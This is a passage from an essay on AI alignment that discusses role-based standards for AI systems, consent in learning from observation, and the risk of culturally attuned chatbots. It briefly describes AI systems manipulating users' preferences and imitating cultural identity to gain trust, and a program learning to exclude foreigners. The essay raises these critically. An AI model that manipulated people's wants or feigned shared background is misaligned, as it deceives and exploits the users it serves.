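Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make the principles more specific by tying them to each machine's purpose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. Many systems would follow different standards, instead of one system designed to satisfy humanity as a whole.

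Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an AI assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think much current training already works this way, though this goes unacknowledged. A rater who compares two chatbot answers is mostly judging which better answers the question, not which would be better for the rater's own life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function can be adequate for a limited job such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. It suits an assistant that stays with someone for years much less well, because people change. Some come to want less because little is available to them, and others deliberately take up a new way of life. Their later preferences are not always better informed than their earlier ones, so the assistant can't simply wait for the true ones to appear. If it aims only to satisfy whatever the person wants now,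 it may end up manipulating those wants.

The letting program shows the appeal of this approach. Its role is to find tenants who will pay the rent and look after the property. A landlord's dislike of foreigners is irrelevant to that role, so the program can disregard it without calculating how much the landlord would enjoy a refusal or the applicant would suffer from it.

But letting agents in a prejudiced town may regard keeping foreigners out as part of their job, and a machine that learned the role by watching them would again learn to exclude foreigners. This is why the agreement matters so much to the argument, and why it has to include the applicants. Even then, an applicant who needs a flat by Friday will accept almost any terms, so an agreement between unequal parties may be no fairer than the custom it replaces. A general-purpose assistant raises a different problem because its role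 is so broad. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't obviously settle whether it should help a worried user read a partner's messages.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want machines that can reason about what people ought to prefer. They point to existing logics of duty and argument, which can be used to derive the consequences of people's judgements and find conflicts between them. Such a program could detect that a landlord says only income matters but rejects applicants who earn enough. It could then flag the inconsistency, whereas a program that fits rewards to behaviour would reproduce it. Logic can't determine whether the landlord should change the stated rule or the practice, but it could help people revise their values instead of reinforcing the ones they have.

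### Being watched and being imitated

Each player in the cooking game ticked a box to consent before the experiment started, and a university ethics board approved the study. A machine that kept learning from a whole community would observe many people who had not consented. If five of six tenants agree to a kitchen robot that watches them, the sixth can refuse only by staying out of the kitchen, and guests may not know that the robot is learning. Russell counts the abundance of data as a reason for optimism, since billions of machines could observe people through cameras, keyboards and touch screens, subject to privacy constraints.

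Individual consent also covers only the people who give it. The 110 Latino players agreed to take part in a study, but a company that installed their agent in other Latino households would be using the players' behaviour to make guesses about people who had not consented. Opting out can also skew the data. If the people who distrust a machine are the ones who opt out, it will learn the values of those who trust it. Telling people that a machine is learning from them changes the data too, because they may behave better than usual or try to teach it. That is a reason to interpret the data carefully, but it doesn't justify watching people in secret.

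Oliveira and colleagues warn of a different abuse, in which someone uses a culturally attuned machine to imitate a person's cultural identity and so gain that person's trust. A machine could do this to millions of people, far more than the few a human swindler can deceive at a time. In the researchers' experiment, a minute of help from the bot made players much more generous, which shows how easily a program can influence people's conduct.

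Adapting to a user's customs is often beneficial. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot that knows when its user is fasting can give better advice about when to take tablets. The danger is that a machine's manner may suggest a shared background it doesn't have, and that the user may trust it for that reason. Oliveira and colleagues call for research on when such adaptation is acceptable and for safeguards against abuse. They also suggest that cultural attunement could attract users and bring commercial success, which gives honest companies a motive to adapt their machines more than users' interests require. Requiring machines to identify themselves as machines would help, but users would still not know whose behaviour had shaped the machine's manner or what the company hoped to gain from it.
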